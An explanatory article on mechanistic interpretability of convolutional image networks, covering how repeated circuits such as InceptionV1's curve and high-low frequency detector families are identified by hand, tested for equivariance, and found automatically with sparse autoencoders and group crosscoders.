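# Reducing repeated circuits in convolutional vision networks to understood units

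## What are repeated circuits in an image network, and why reduce them?

An image-recognition network takes in the pixels of a picture and computes, through a stack of layers, a score for each kind of object the picture might show. Training on labelled pictures adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the scores are right, and this process also produces detectors for visual features such as curves. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal parts, have found the same detector many times over in such networks. For instance, a network may have a detector for a curve that bulges upwards and near-copies for the same curve turned a little further round, each with correspondingly turned wiring to the layer before. These sets of matching detectors and wiring are repeated circuits. Reducing them means replacing many copies with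 one part, or with one description that covers them all, so that people have less to study when they want to understand the network.

### What a convolutional layer computes

Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A greyscale picture is a grid of numbers, and a kernel is a much smaller grid of weights, 5×5 for example. The network places the kernel over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the products. It repeats this across the picture, and the sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the patch resembles the pattern in the kernel.

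A colour picture consists of three grids (red, green and blue), so a detector in the first layer has three kernels, one for each, and adds up their results. A detector in a later layer has one kernel for every detector in the layer before. Written out, the value of detector $k$ at position $(x, y)$ is

$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} K_{c\to k}(i,j)\;a_c(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

where $a_c$ is the grid of values from detector $c$ in the earlier layer, $K_{c\to k}$ is the kernel that connects the two, and $b_k$ is a constant that training also sets. The outer step, $\max(0,\cdot)$, turns negative sums into zero. Engineers call it ReLU, for "rectified linear unit".

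Each such detector is a unit, or channel, and its kernels together are its filter. The literature also calls units neurons, which causes some trouble with counting, discussed below. The grid of values $a_k$ is called the unit's feature map because, as the thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains, a high value usually marks a place where the picture contains whatever the filter has learned to recognise. An early unit depends on only a small neighbourhood. A 5×5 kernel reaches two pixels in each direction, and the textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* shows that two such layers in a row reach four.

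The kernel in the formula does not depend on $x$ or $y$, so the layer applies the same weights at every position. This is called weight sharing or weight tying.

### InceptionV1 and the first reduction

Much of the founding work on repeated circuits used a single network, InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network, which set a new state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. InceptionV1 is small and old now, but many people have studied the same copy of it, so a researcher can refer to a unit by number and colleagues will know which one it is.

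InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. The first three are ordinary convolutions, which researchers call conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2. The "Inception modules" come next, starting with mixed3a and mixed3b. Each module runs convolutions with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 kernels in parallel with a branch that pools (keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood), then stacks the resulting maps. Interpretability researchers usually call the three convolutions and first two modules "early vision". The sizes below come from Szegedy and colleagues' description of the network, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

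| Layer | Kernel sizes | Units | Positions in each map | Position-specific neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 64 | 112×112 = 12,544 | 802,816 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 64 | 56×56 = 3,136 | 200,704 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 192 | 56×56 = 3,136 | 602,112 |
| mixed3a | mixed | 256 | 28×28 = 784 | 200,704 |
| mixed3b | mixed | 480 | 28×28 = 784 | 376,320 |
| All five | | 1,056 | | 2,182,656 |

The last column shows how much repetition convolution has already removed. If the first layer had no weight sharing, every value in every map would need its own neuron with its own weights, and one unit of conv2d0 would become 12,544 neurons, each covering a different position. Those neurons could learn to detect different things, but many would learn to detect the same thing. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes this repetition in fully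 connected networks, in which every neuron has separate weights to every pixel. When such a network is trained on a visual task, its first layer learns Gabor filters (small patches of parallel light and dark stripes, which respond to edges) over and over, at different positions, orientations and scales. The underlying problem, according to the lecture notes *Convolutional Nets*, is that the network has to learn from scratch even that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. Convolution builds the copies at different positions into the architecture, so there is only one set of weights per unit to learn or interpret.

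Chris Olah, first author of the equivariance article, estimated in the note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that weight sharing often cuts the number of unique neurons in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more in networks trained on ImageNet. This is right for the first layer of InceptionV1, where the factor is 12,544, but too high for the other four layers in the table, where the maps are smaller. For all five layers together, the factor is about 2,070.

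The same note compares those thousand or so units with the roughly 150 million neurons of V1, the first visual area of the human cortex. V1 has some 140,000 times as many, and weight sharing explains only part of the difference. Even with all 2.2 million position-specific neurons counted separately, InceptionV1's early vision would be about 70 times smaller than V1. Still, a few people can go through a thousand units one at a time, which would be impractical with two million.

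### Features, circuits and families

Most of the vocabulary for this work comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It defines a feature as any single number computed from the input. The useful features are "meaningful" ones, which respond to a property of the image that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A feature is often the activation of one unit, but it can also be a weighted sum over several units in a layer, which the paper calls a direction. The definition includes directions because some units respond to more than one kind of thing. One unit deep in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units are called polysemantic, and Olah and colleagues attribute them to superposition, the storing of more features than there are units.

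A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The connection between two units in neighbouring layers is a kernel, which can be viewed as a small picture. Positive weights show where activity in the earlier unit excites the later one, and negative weights show where it inhibits the later one. For many InceptionV1 units, the 5×5 picture combines the weights of two convolutions. The network reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution before applying a 5×5 one, and Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU in between. A family is a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing.

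### The kinds of repetition

The simplest kind of repeated circuit is a duplicate, a unit that responds to nearly the same inputs at the same places as another unit. Wide networks contain many duplicates. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) studied the last hidden layer of several convolutional networks and found that its neurons tend to split into groups once the layer is wide enough. Neurons in the same group carry identical information and differ only by statistically independent noise. This happened only in networks that fitted their training data perfectly and were trained with regularisation, which restrains the weights.

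Other copies differ by a shift. Convolution should remove these, and it mostly does, but some remain. In *Doubly Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhai, Lu and colleagues (2016) took pairs of filters from the same layer, slid one over the other by a pixel or more, and recorded the best match. They tested AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and the 19-layer network VGG-19. In every convolutional layer of both networks, the average best match after a shift of at most one pixel was well above that for random filters of the same shape.

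The largest and most studied group consists of copies that differ by some other change to the image. Olah and colleagues' catalogue for InceptionV1 has examples of each:

- Rotation: the curve detectors come in ten orientations.
- Reflection: dog-snout detectors come in left-facing and right-facing versions. Mirrored pairs like this become common in the middle layers, where rotated copies grow rarer.
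- Hue: "colour centre-surround" units respond to one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it, and there are versions for different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

The kinds of variation can overlap. For a unit that responds to one hue on the left and its opposite on the right, swapping the hues has the same effect as rotating the unit 180 degrees. Some variations that Olah and colleagues include, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of one dog-head detector, are not geometric.

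Edge filters also come in pairs of opposite sign. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) searched AlexNet's first layer for the filter least similar to each filter, and usually found one close to its negative, with light and dark swapped. They attribute this to ReLU, which turns negative responses into zero. A filter that responds positively to a dark-to-light edge responds negatively to a light-to-dark one, so the network has to learn a second filter to keep that information. The pairing becomes weaker in deeper layers.

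Lastly, the same feature can recur at different scales, usually in different layers. For example, InceptionV1 has small circle detectors in its early layers and large ones in later layers. A family does not normally include such copies, because by definition it is confined to one layer.

Little of this seems specific to InceptionV1, an older network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in a vision transformer, a newer design that processes image patches with a mechanism called attention. Each detector responds to a particular angle, and together they cover the full range. The paper examines one detector's circuit in detail, and that circuit resembles those in InceptionV1. These detectors are features that a sparse autoencoder (a small auxiliary network) extracted from the model's activations, not single units.

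### Which copies can be fused

Duplicates and transformed copies need quite different treatment, even though both can be described as redundancy.

Suppose units 1 and 2 are exact duplicates, so that $a_1 = a_2$ on every image. A unit in the next layer receives $K_1 * a_1 + K_2 * a_2$ from them, where $*$ stands for sliding the kernel over the map. Since convolution is linear, this equals $(K_1 + K_2) * a_1$. We can therefore add unit 2's outgoing kernels to those of unit 1 and remove unit 2 without changing the network's output. Ding, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating Identical Filter Redundancy for Efficient Pruning on Deep and Complicated CNN*, use this identity to compress networks. They train filters to become identical, then merge them without loss.

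Adding the kernels is essential. Suppose two duplicates feed a later unit with weights of +101 and −100, so that together they contribute +1 times their activation. Deleting one without adjusting the other makes that contribution about a hundred times too large. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar construction to distinguish "redundant" units, whose activity is a linear combination of other units' activity, from "prunable" units, which can simply be removed. A unit can have either property without the other.

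Now suppose instead that unit 2 is unit 1 turned by 90 degrees. The two activations agree on hardly any image. On an upward curve unit 1 is active and unit 2 is silent, and later layers depend on the difference, for instance to tell a circle from a wavy line. Adding the kernels together would destroy it. The left-facing and right-facing snout detectors are similar twins, and yet each does a job that the other cannot do. (A shifted copy is a borderline case. If the layer moves its kernels one pixel at a time, the copy's map is just the original's map displaced, and a slightly larger kernel in the next layer could absorb the displacement.)

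That leaves two ways to reduce transformed copies. One is to reduce the description and leave the network alone: write down one template, the list of transformations, and any exceptions. The network still has ten curve detectors, but its reader has one thing to learn about them. The other is to force the copies to share weights, as convolution does for position. Olah and colleagues write the requirement as

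$$W_{a\to b} = W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

The weight from $a$ to $b$ must equal the weight from the transformed $a$ to the transformed $b$, for every transformation $T$ in the chosen set. The network then stores one set of weights and computes all the copies from it.

Shang and colleagues did this for opposite-sign pairs. They made each filter output both its positive part and the size of its negative part, which let them halve the number of filters. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, their network with 0.7 million weights had an error rate of 8.37%, compared with 9.17% for the original with 1.4 million, so the sharing seems to have helped there. But they had to train a new network. Someone who wants to understand an existing network can borrow the idea and may learn from comparing the two networks, but this doesn't simplify the existing one.

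### Why a researcher wants fewer parts

Engineers merge units to save memory and time, while interpretability researchers do so to make the network easier to understand. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens studying a trained network to reverse engineering a compiled program, the long string of machine instructions that remains when the readable source code is gone. Compilers often "inline" a function, pasting its instructions into every place that uses it, so anyone reading the result meets the same passage repeatedly, slightly altered to fit its surroundings. A reader who notices that these passages are one function needs to understand it only once. Olah and colleagues compare a family of transformed copies in a network to these inlined passages.

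Grouping units into families helps more with studying connections than with studying the units themselves. Between mixed3a and mixed3b there are 256 × 480 = 122,880 pairs of units, each with weights to inspect. If the units in both layers belong to families, whole blocks of these pairs may follow one pattern.

All this assumes that someone has understood the one copy. A unit is understood here when a person can state the image property it responds to, show how its incoming weights produce that response, and say what later units use it for. Evidence must be able to refute this account. Olah and colleagues' test is that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) met a higher standard, which few units have had to meet, by building curve detectors from scratch based on an account of how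 the learned ones work. The artificial units' responses approximated those of the originals across a range of curve sizes and orientations.

A unit that fires for curves is easily labelled a curve detector without further evidence. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against this, drawing on both neuroscience and machine learning. What a unit responds to, whether the network uses that response, and what the unit contributes to the computation are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence. Earlier experiments had found that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance for the task, though others found interpretable units whose manipulation changed what the network did. Hu and colleagues also advise treating the idea that the unit is the right thing to explain as a hypothesis. That hypothesis is clearly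 wrong for the cat-and-car unit above, and an account of ten copies of a unit is worth no more than the account of the first.

It is uncertain how much there is to gain beyond what convolution already gives. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that the right architecture, with more kinds of sharing built in, might take "another order of magnitude" off the complexity of early vision. In the rough note *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah wrote that the repetition can simplify circuits in early vision by as much as 50 times. He warned at the start of the note that he might not stand by its content after more thought. The two figures need not conflict, since the first concerns the complexity of early vision as a whole and the second is an upper figure for its circuits.

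## How do researchers recognise by hand that units detect the same feature?

To replace ten curve detectors with one description, a researcher must first find the ten and show that they differ only in orientation. Chris Olah's team, then at OpenAI, looked for such families throughout the early layers of InceptionV1. The work grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on each of the 1,056 units in those layers, and the team published its taxonomy in 2020.

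### Sorting the first 1,056 units

The team drew on four kinds of evidence about a unit:

- Feature visualisation: a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Any pattern that emerges is there because it made the unit respond more strongly.
- Dataset examples: these are the ImageNet photographs, or patches of them, that activate the unit most.
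- Incoming weights: the team looked at which units in the previous layer have the strongest connections to this one, measuring a kernel's strength by the square root of the sum of its squared weights.
- Outgoing weights: the same measure picks out the units in the next layer that depend on this one most.

Researchers put units into one family if the units seemed to detect the same thing in different orientations or colours. The table gives examples of these families and the sizes of some.

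| Layer | Units | Examples of families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, together about 85% of the layer |
| conv2d1 | 64 | "Complex Gabors", which respond to an edge whichever side is dark |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Line detectors (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves, corners |
| mixed3a | 256 | High-low frequency detectors (15 units), early curves, small circles, triangles |
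| mixed3b | 480 | Curve detectors (10 units), object boundaries, parting fur |

The figure for the first layer comes from *Distill*, an item on the taxonomy in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, which also lists more than a dozen categories in mixed3b. Units in deeper layers were harder to sort. Many mixed3b units are too complicated to describe as detecting a shape or a texture, but they don't pick out a specific object either. Some seem to be a step towards detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

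The team spent only a few minutes on many of the units but months on the curve family, which it had expected to take a week.

### Seven arguments about curve detectors

A quick look can mislead. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the curve detectors, unit 379 of mixed3b, show clocks, so someone with only those photographs might call it a clock detector. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that such units really detect curves:

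1. Feature visualisation: optimising an image for the unit reliably produces curves.
2. Dataset examples: photographs that activate the unit strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, while those that activate it moderately contain less perfect ones.
3. Synthetic examples: the unit responds as expected to drawn curves with varying orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
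4. Joint tuning: as a researcher rotates an image that activates one detector, that detector gradually falls silent and the one for the next orientation becomes active.
5. Feature implementation: a researcher can read a method for detecting curves off the incoming weights.
6. Feature use: the later units that depend on it detect things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: the hand-built curve detectors mentioned earlier behave much like the learned ones.

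Most of these arguments concern one unit at a time. Ten units could each pass the feature-visualisation test and still differ in the radii they respond to, or in how far a curve can turn before they stop responding. Only joint tuning directly tests whether several units are copies of one another, though synthetic examples can do so if every unit in the family is tested on the same drawings. The arguments from weights help to show this only when someone compares the weights of several units and finds the same pattern rotated.

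### The curve detector experiments

The ten detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. The team studied unit 379 most closely because some experiments needed a lot of manual work. Across ImageNet, its value before the ReLU averages about −200 and is positive in only 11% of cases.

One member of the team sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the unit's activations. The sample contained a fixed number of patches from each 100-wide band of activation. The four labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", the last for curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation. The labels separated cleanly by activation, with clear curves at the highest values and opposing curves at the most negative. Some patches labelled unrelated also activated the unit. The team traced which inputs were responsible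 and found that many of these patches contained faint curves the labeller had missed.

Strong activations are so rare that, after weighting by frequency, most patches labelled as curves produce a weak response or none. The team attributed this partly to labelling errors and did not calculate what share of all curves the unit detects. Instead, it weighted each activation level by both size and frequency, and found that curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. The photographs are therefore good evidence that a strong response indicates a curve, but much weaker evidence that a curve will produce a response.

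For the joint tuning test, the team took photographs that activate one detector, rotated them, and recorded how all the detectors responded at each angle. Each unit's response formed a roughly bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation. As the image turned out of one unit's range, the next unit's activation rose, and so on round the circle. If the units are rotated copies, their responses should have the form

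$$a_k(\theta)\approx g(\theta-\theta_k)$$

where $\theta$ is the orientation of the curve, $\theta_k$ is the orientation to which unit $k$ responds most, and $g$ is one bump shape shared by the whole family. Two things have to hold: the peaks must lie at different angles, and the bumps must have the same shape. Units that merely took turns would meet only the first condition.

Photographs can be altered in only a few ways, so the team also drew curves from scratch, varying orientation and curvature separately. Some of these simple drawings activated a unit by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Tightly bent curves activated each unit over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones. This makes sense because a tighter curve contains more directions (a full circle contains all of them). Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

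Sharp angles were a harder test, because a unit that responded to anything with roughly the right slope would also respond to them. The units responded when one arm of the angle lined up with the edge of their preferred curve. But their response grew steadily as the team rounded the corner into an arc, as one would expect of a curve detector.

The drawings also showed that tiny changes in orientation or curvature, barely visible to a person, sometimes moved an activation by several standard deviations. Two detectors with the same average response curve could therefore still respond differently to a particular image.

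The ten units cover the circle of orientations unevenly. Even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart, but there are two large gaps near the top of the circle and smaller ones near the bottom. Other units, which the team calls double curve detectors because they respond to curves in two orientations, help to fill the gaps, and automatic methods have since found further curve features there.

The team used the same drawings to follow curve detection through four layers. The curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a have weak "echoes": they also respond a little to curves turned by 180 degrees. The echoes are gone in mixed3b. By mixed4a it is no longer clear what should count as a curve detector. The team concluded that unit 406 in that layer is better described as a detector for tilted circles than for upward curves, because its photographs show the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant. These rims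 also explain the unit's extra responses at two other angles. The team offered it as an example of how subjective such labels can be.

### High-low frequency detectors

Someone sorting units by eye may find only the features they already have in mind. Curve detectors are easy to imagine in advance, and neuroscientists already knew of similar cells in animals. But *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a that detect a feature its authors would not have expected to find. These units respond to fine, busy texture on one side and smooth or blurry content on the other. In photographs, they often respond where a sharply focused object stands against a blurred background, though brushed metal beside a shiny screen also activates them.

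The team tested these units much as it had tested the curve detectors. It drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. Varying the ratio showed that these preferences did not depend on one particular pattern.

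Two neuroscientists independently found what look like the same units. In *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, Entezari and Bair (2019) looked for units in AlexNet that respond to blur, because some cells in the monkey visual cortex do. They showed the network 362 shapes at seven levels of blur. Only seven of the 256 units in its second convolutional layer met their strict criterion, and only one of those responded to a boundary between blurred and sharp regions. They then inspected all 256 units by eye, using the photographs that activated each unit most strongly and a picture of which parts of those photographs drove the response. They counted 36 units, or 14% of the layer, that mainly detect such boundaries, and another 16 that do so secondarily.

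The formal test missed most of these units because blurring a whole image strengthens the response to one half of a unit's field and weakens the response to the other, so the total need not rise. Inspection by eye worked better here than synthetic stimuli designed for a different question. The count is still subjective, as Entezari and Bair acknowledge, but it came from people outside Olah's team who had set out to find something else.

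They also predicted that brains might contain cells of this kind. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe partly similar cells in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They trained a network to predict how neurons respond to photographs and used it to generate varied images that should activate each neuron strongly. When the same mice saw these images, the neurons responded on average 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image. Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part responded to a fine texture even when the texture shifted, and the other needed a particular coarse pattern. The division tended to follow object boundaries. These cells are more specific than the InceptionV1 units because they need one fixed pattern, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

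### Which transformations form a group?

The variations within families range from exact geometric operations to loose analogies. In their article on equivariance, Olah and colleagues link the exact operations to the mathematical idea of a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing. Doing one member after another always gives a member of the set, and every member has an opposite in the set that undoes it. Rotations by multiples of 36 degrees form a group of ten, because ten 36-degree turns make a full circle.

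Let $f(x)$ be the list of ten curve activations at one position in image $x$. If the detectors were perfect, evenly spaced copies, then for every rotation $g$ in the group

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

On the left, $g$ rotates the image around that position. On the right, it moves each activation to the detector for the new orientation. Rotating the image would thus have the same effect as rearranging the units, which is what equivariance means here. Olah and colleagues think the real curve detectors approximately satisfy this.

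Symmetrical features need fewer rotated copies. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors repeat after 180 degrees. Units for hatched texture repeat after 90 degrees. Hues also form a cycle around the colour wheel. Horizontal reflection is the smallest interesting case, since reflecting an image twice restores it. Reflected pairs in the middle layers include detectors for S-shaped curves and for a person standing beside an animal.

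In colour-contrast units the cycles of hue and rotation overlap, since swapping the two hues amounts to half a turn. With $h$ for the hue on one side and $\theta$ for the angle of the boundary:

$$(h+180^\circ,\ \theta)=(h,\ \theta+180^\circ)$$

Every detector therefore has two labels. For example, six hues and eight angles give 48 combinations but only 24 different detectors. A researcher who treated hue and rotation as independent would expect twice as many different detectors as are possible.

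The looser cases fall short of being groups in several ways. In some families, the transformation leads to a detector that the network never learned. Snout length is further from being a group, because lengthening a short snout gives a long one, but lengthening it again leads out of the family, and further repetition never leads back. The operation also applies only to images that contain a snout, whereas any image can be rotated. Exchanging a person for a dog undoes itself when repeated, but no simple rule for moving or recolouring pixels can make the exchange. Changing the camera perspective has the same limitation; Olah and colleagues found units for different perspectives in a network trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

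A family is easier to test when its units detect rotated versions of the same feature, because a researcher can rotate any image and predict which unit will respond next. To test a family whose units detect dog snouts of different lengths, a researcher would have to collect matching photographs or build a three-dimensional model of a dog, and even then no exact rule predicts the activations. Looser families like this one may still help people understand the network, but the evidence that their members are copies is weaker.

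### How far to trust the families

Olah's team described the families as ad hoc. The team suspected that some were "real" but called many others categories of convenience, or had little confidence in them. It didn't rule out that a different taxonomy would be better. Researchers tested the curve and high-low frequency families far more than most, so the success of those two is weak evidence about a family that someone put together in a few minutes.

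The network's architecture provides some independent support for treating "curve-related" as a category. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, all 30 curve-related features in mixed3b are in the branch with 5×5 kernels, one of the layer's four parallel branches. That branch has only 96 of the layer's 480 units, so the clustering is very unlikely to be chance. However, larger kernels may suit curves, so the clustering doesn't show that the features are copies of one another.

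Finding the same features in other networks is broader evidence. Olah and colleagues found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNetV2-50, and saw some low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* adds InceptionV4 and reports that the detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 all lie between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. Each network's detectors together cover the full circle of directions. In the version of AlexNet trained on Places365, the paper reports only candidate detectors, for three directions.

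*Zoom In* calls its own evidence on recurrence anecdotal. Two units in different networks can respond to many of the same images but detect different things, such as fur and dog bodies. Ruling this out would take careful tests of each feature in many networks, followed by a comparison of the weights that build it. The examples make it unlikely that these two families are accidents of one training run, but they can't establish which units belong in less studied families.

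Olah and colleagues also used their hand-sorted families to make a prediction. They trained a network loosely modelled on InceptionV1 in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. If the families were right, similar ones should appear among the units with rotated copies. In mixed3b they found counterparts of the curve, boundary and parting-fur detectors, and of the "divot" detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out. The network classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it, and the team again judged the resemblance by eye. But similar families might not have appeared, so this was a better test than sorting alone.

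Later researchers have added some of the controls that sorting by eye needs. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people annotated 6,600 features from three vision transformers, 200 per layer, and cross-checked one another's interpretations. In a separate blind test, raters and 16 non-experts judged whether features and raw units were interpretable, and both groups found the features clearer. These controls guard against wishful labelling of a single feature, but they do not test whether two features belong to the same family.

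In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that InceptionV1's curve detectors are not really separate copies, but split up one continuous variable, the orientation of a curve. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each dictionary entry is a block of several directions instead of one. A single block, with 16 dimensions available, stayed active for curves at every orientation, and its output traced a closed loop as a drawn curve turned through a full circle.

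They then split that loop into Fourier modes, waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The waves that repeat once, twice and three times account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. The twice-repeating wave has the same value for a curve and its upside-down version, which Fel and colleagues use to explain why some curve-detecting families wrap round at 180 degrees. This might also explain the echoes in the earlier layers. This explanation isn't needed for line detectors, because a line looks the same upside down.

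The loop is consistent with the older description, because ten evenly spaced units with the same bell-shaped response would also trace a closed loop as the curve turned, and that loop would split into the same kinds of waves. It does make it more natural to count one variable, orientation, which the network samples at about ten points. Fel and colleagues blame the large number of curve features from ordinary sparse autoencoders on the tool, which seems fair. But the ten units each have their own weights in the network, and a description of the single variable would still have to explain how those weights produce it.

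## Can families of copies be found automatically?

Sorting units by hand finds a copy only if the copy has its own unit, and many features probably don't. Superposition lets a network represent more feature directions than it has units. For instance, two units can represent three directions 120 degrees apart. If the first feature is active with strength 1, a later unit that reads the second direction receives cos 120° = −0.5. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the later unit doesn't respond to the first feature. Errors arise when several features are active at once, but this seldom happens if each feature is rare.

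A search of individual units will miss a curve detector spread over three of them, because each unit also responds to other features. For example, Olah's team could not categorise unit 44 of conv2d1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later found that this unit contributes to features for colour contrast, complex Gabors and brightness gradients in various orientations. The gradient features look like rotated copies of one feature, and nobody could have found them by looking for one unit per orientation.

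### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. Let $x$ be the list of all the units' activations at one position in an image. An encoder computes a strength $z_i$ for every feature in a large dictionary, and a decoder adds up the features' directions $f_i$ in those strengths:

$$z_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i),\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_i z_i(x)\,f_i$$

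Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following as small as possible on average:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i(x)\,\lVert f_i\rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activations. The second penalises every active feature, which pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The training objective doesn't specify curves or any other kind of feature to find.

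Gorton trained one autoencoder for each of the five early layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b, on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce only small activations, so Gorton sampled positions in proportion to the size of their activations. Each autoencoder's dictionary had two to eight times as many features as its input had units. Mixed3a and mixed3b each have four branches, and the autoencoders covered only the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. The dictionary for the mixed3b branch had 768 features, eight times the branch's 96 units.

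To identify curve detectors among these, Gorton reused the drawn curves from the earlier work on units and plotted each feature's response against the angle of the curve. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded most to orientations between the ones those units prefer. Gorton reports that the new detectors fill "several gaps" and plots some of them, but gives no total, so the study doesn't establish how many curve detectors the layer has.

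It also offers some examples of polysemantic units that the autoencoder split:

- Unit 359 of mixed3b is one of the double curve detectors. It splits mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a leftover double-curve feature.
- Unit 376 of mixed3b responds to boundaries, preferably with fur on one side. It splits into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

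Gorton suspected that the leftover double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a larger $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the double-curve feature's highest activation fell and those of the two single-curve features grew. This fits the view that the unit holds two ordinary curve detectors in superposition. If so, the hand-made list of ten was missing copies that share a unit.

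Gorton calls the study a very early report and presents its results as examples, not a systematic survey. Gorton also assumed that each feature stays within a single branch, but a later autoencoder trained on all of mixed3b found features spread across branches. Even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. The curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so this mistake affects them least, but autoencoders trained on single branches will have missed parts of other families.

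### How a group crosscoder works

The autoencoder produces a long list of features but doesn't indicate which are copies of one another. The directions for an upward curve and a leftward curve can be at right angles, just as the directions for a curve and a patch of fur can. Gorton therefore had to use drawn curves to find the curve family, and this method works only for families that someone already has in mind.

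Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, builds the comparison into the training. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that other researchers designed to match features across several layers or several models. The group crosscoder matches them across transformed versions of an image instead:

1. Take a photograph and make 16 rotated versions of it, 22.5 degrees apart and including the original, plus their 16 mirror images.
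2. Run all 32 through InceptionV1 and record the activations of mixed3b at one point, following that point as the image turns.
3. Join the 32 lists of activations end to end. With 480 units in the layer, this gives 15,360 numbers.
4. Give the encoder only the 480 numbers from the untransformed image, from which it computes the strengths $z_i$.
5. Have the decoder predict all 15,360 numbers from those strengths.

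Gorton used ten points per photograph, all inside a circle so that none of them came too near the edge as the image turned. The loss has the same form as before. With $x_0$ for the activations on the untransformed image and $x$ for the full list of 15,360, it is the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i(x_0)\,\lVert f_i\rVert$$

Each dictionary vector $f_i$ now consists of 32 blocks. The first describes how the layer responds to the feature as it appears in the photograph, and each of the others describes how the layer responds once the image has turned or flipped in a particular way. If feature $j$ is a rotated copy of feature $i$, it should have the same blocks in a different order. Gorton measures this with

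$$S_{ij}=\max_{g\in G}\;\cos\big(f_i,\;g(f_j)\big)$$

where $G$ is the group of 32 transformations and $g(f_j)$ is the vector $f_j$ with its blocks reordered to match the transformation $g$. For a rotation, the blocks move round in a cycle. For a reflection, the rotated and mirrored halves change places and some blocks go into reverse order, because a mirror reverses the direction of turning. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

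A simpler example uses a smaller group, with only four anticlockwise rotations, and a layer with six units. U, L, D and R respond to curves that bulge up, left, down and right, while H and V respond to horizontal and vertical lines. Each unit gives 1 for its own pattern and 0 for everything else. A dictionary vector has four blocks of six numbers, with a single 1 in each block. The table shows which unit has the 1 in each block.

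| Feature | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward curve | U | L | D | R |
| Leftward curve | L | D | R | U |
| Horizontal line | H | V | H | V |

The two curve rows have no 1 in the same place, so their cosine is 0. Moving the last block of the second row to the front makes it U, L, D, R, identical to the first row. The cosine is then 1, and so is $S_{ij}$. No reordering brings the line any closer to the curves. An ordinary sparse autoencoder uses only the 0° column, where U, L and H are equally unrelated directions.

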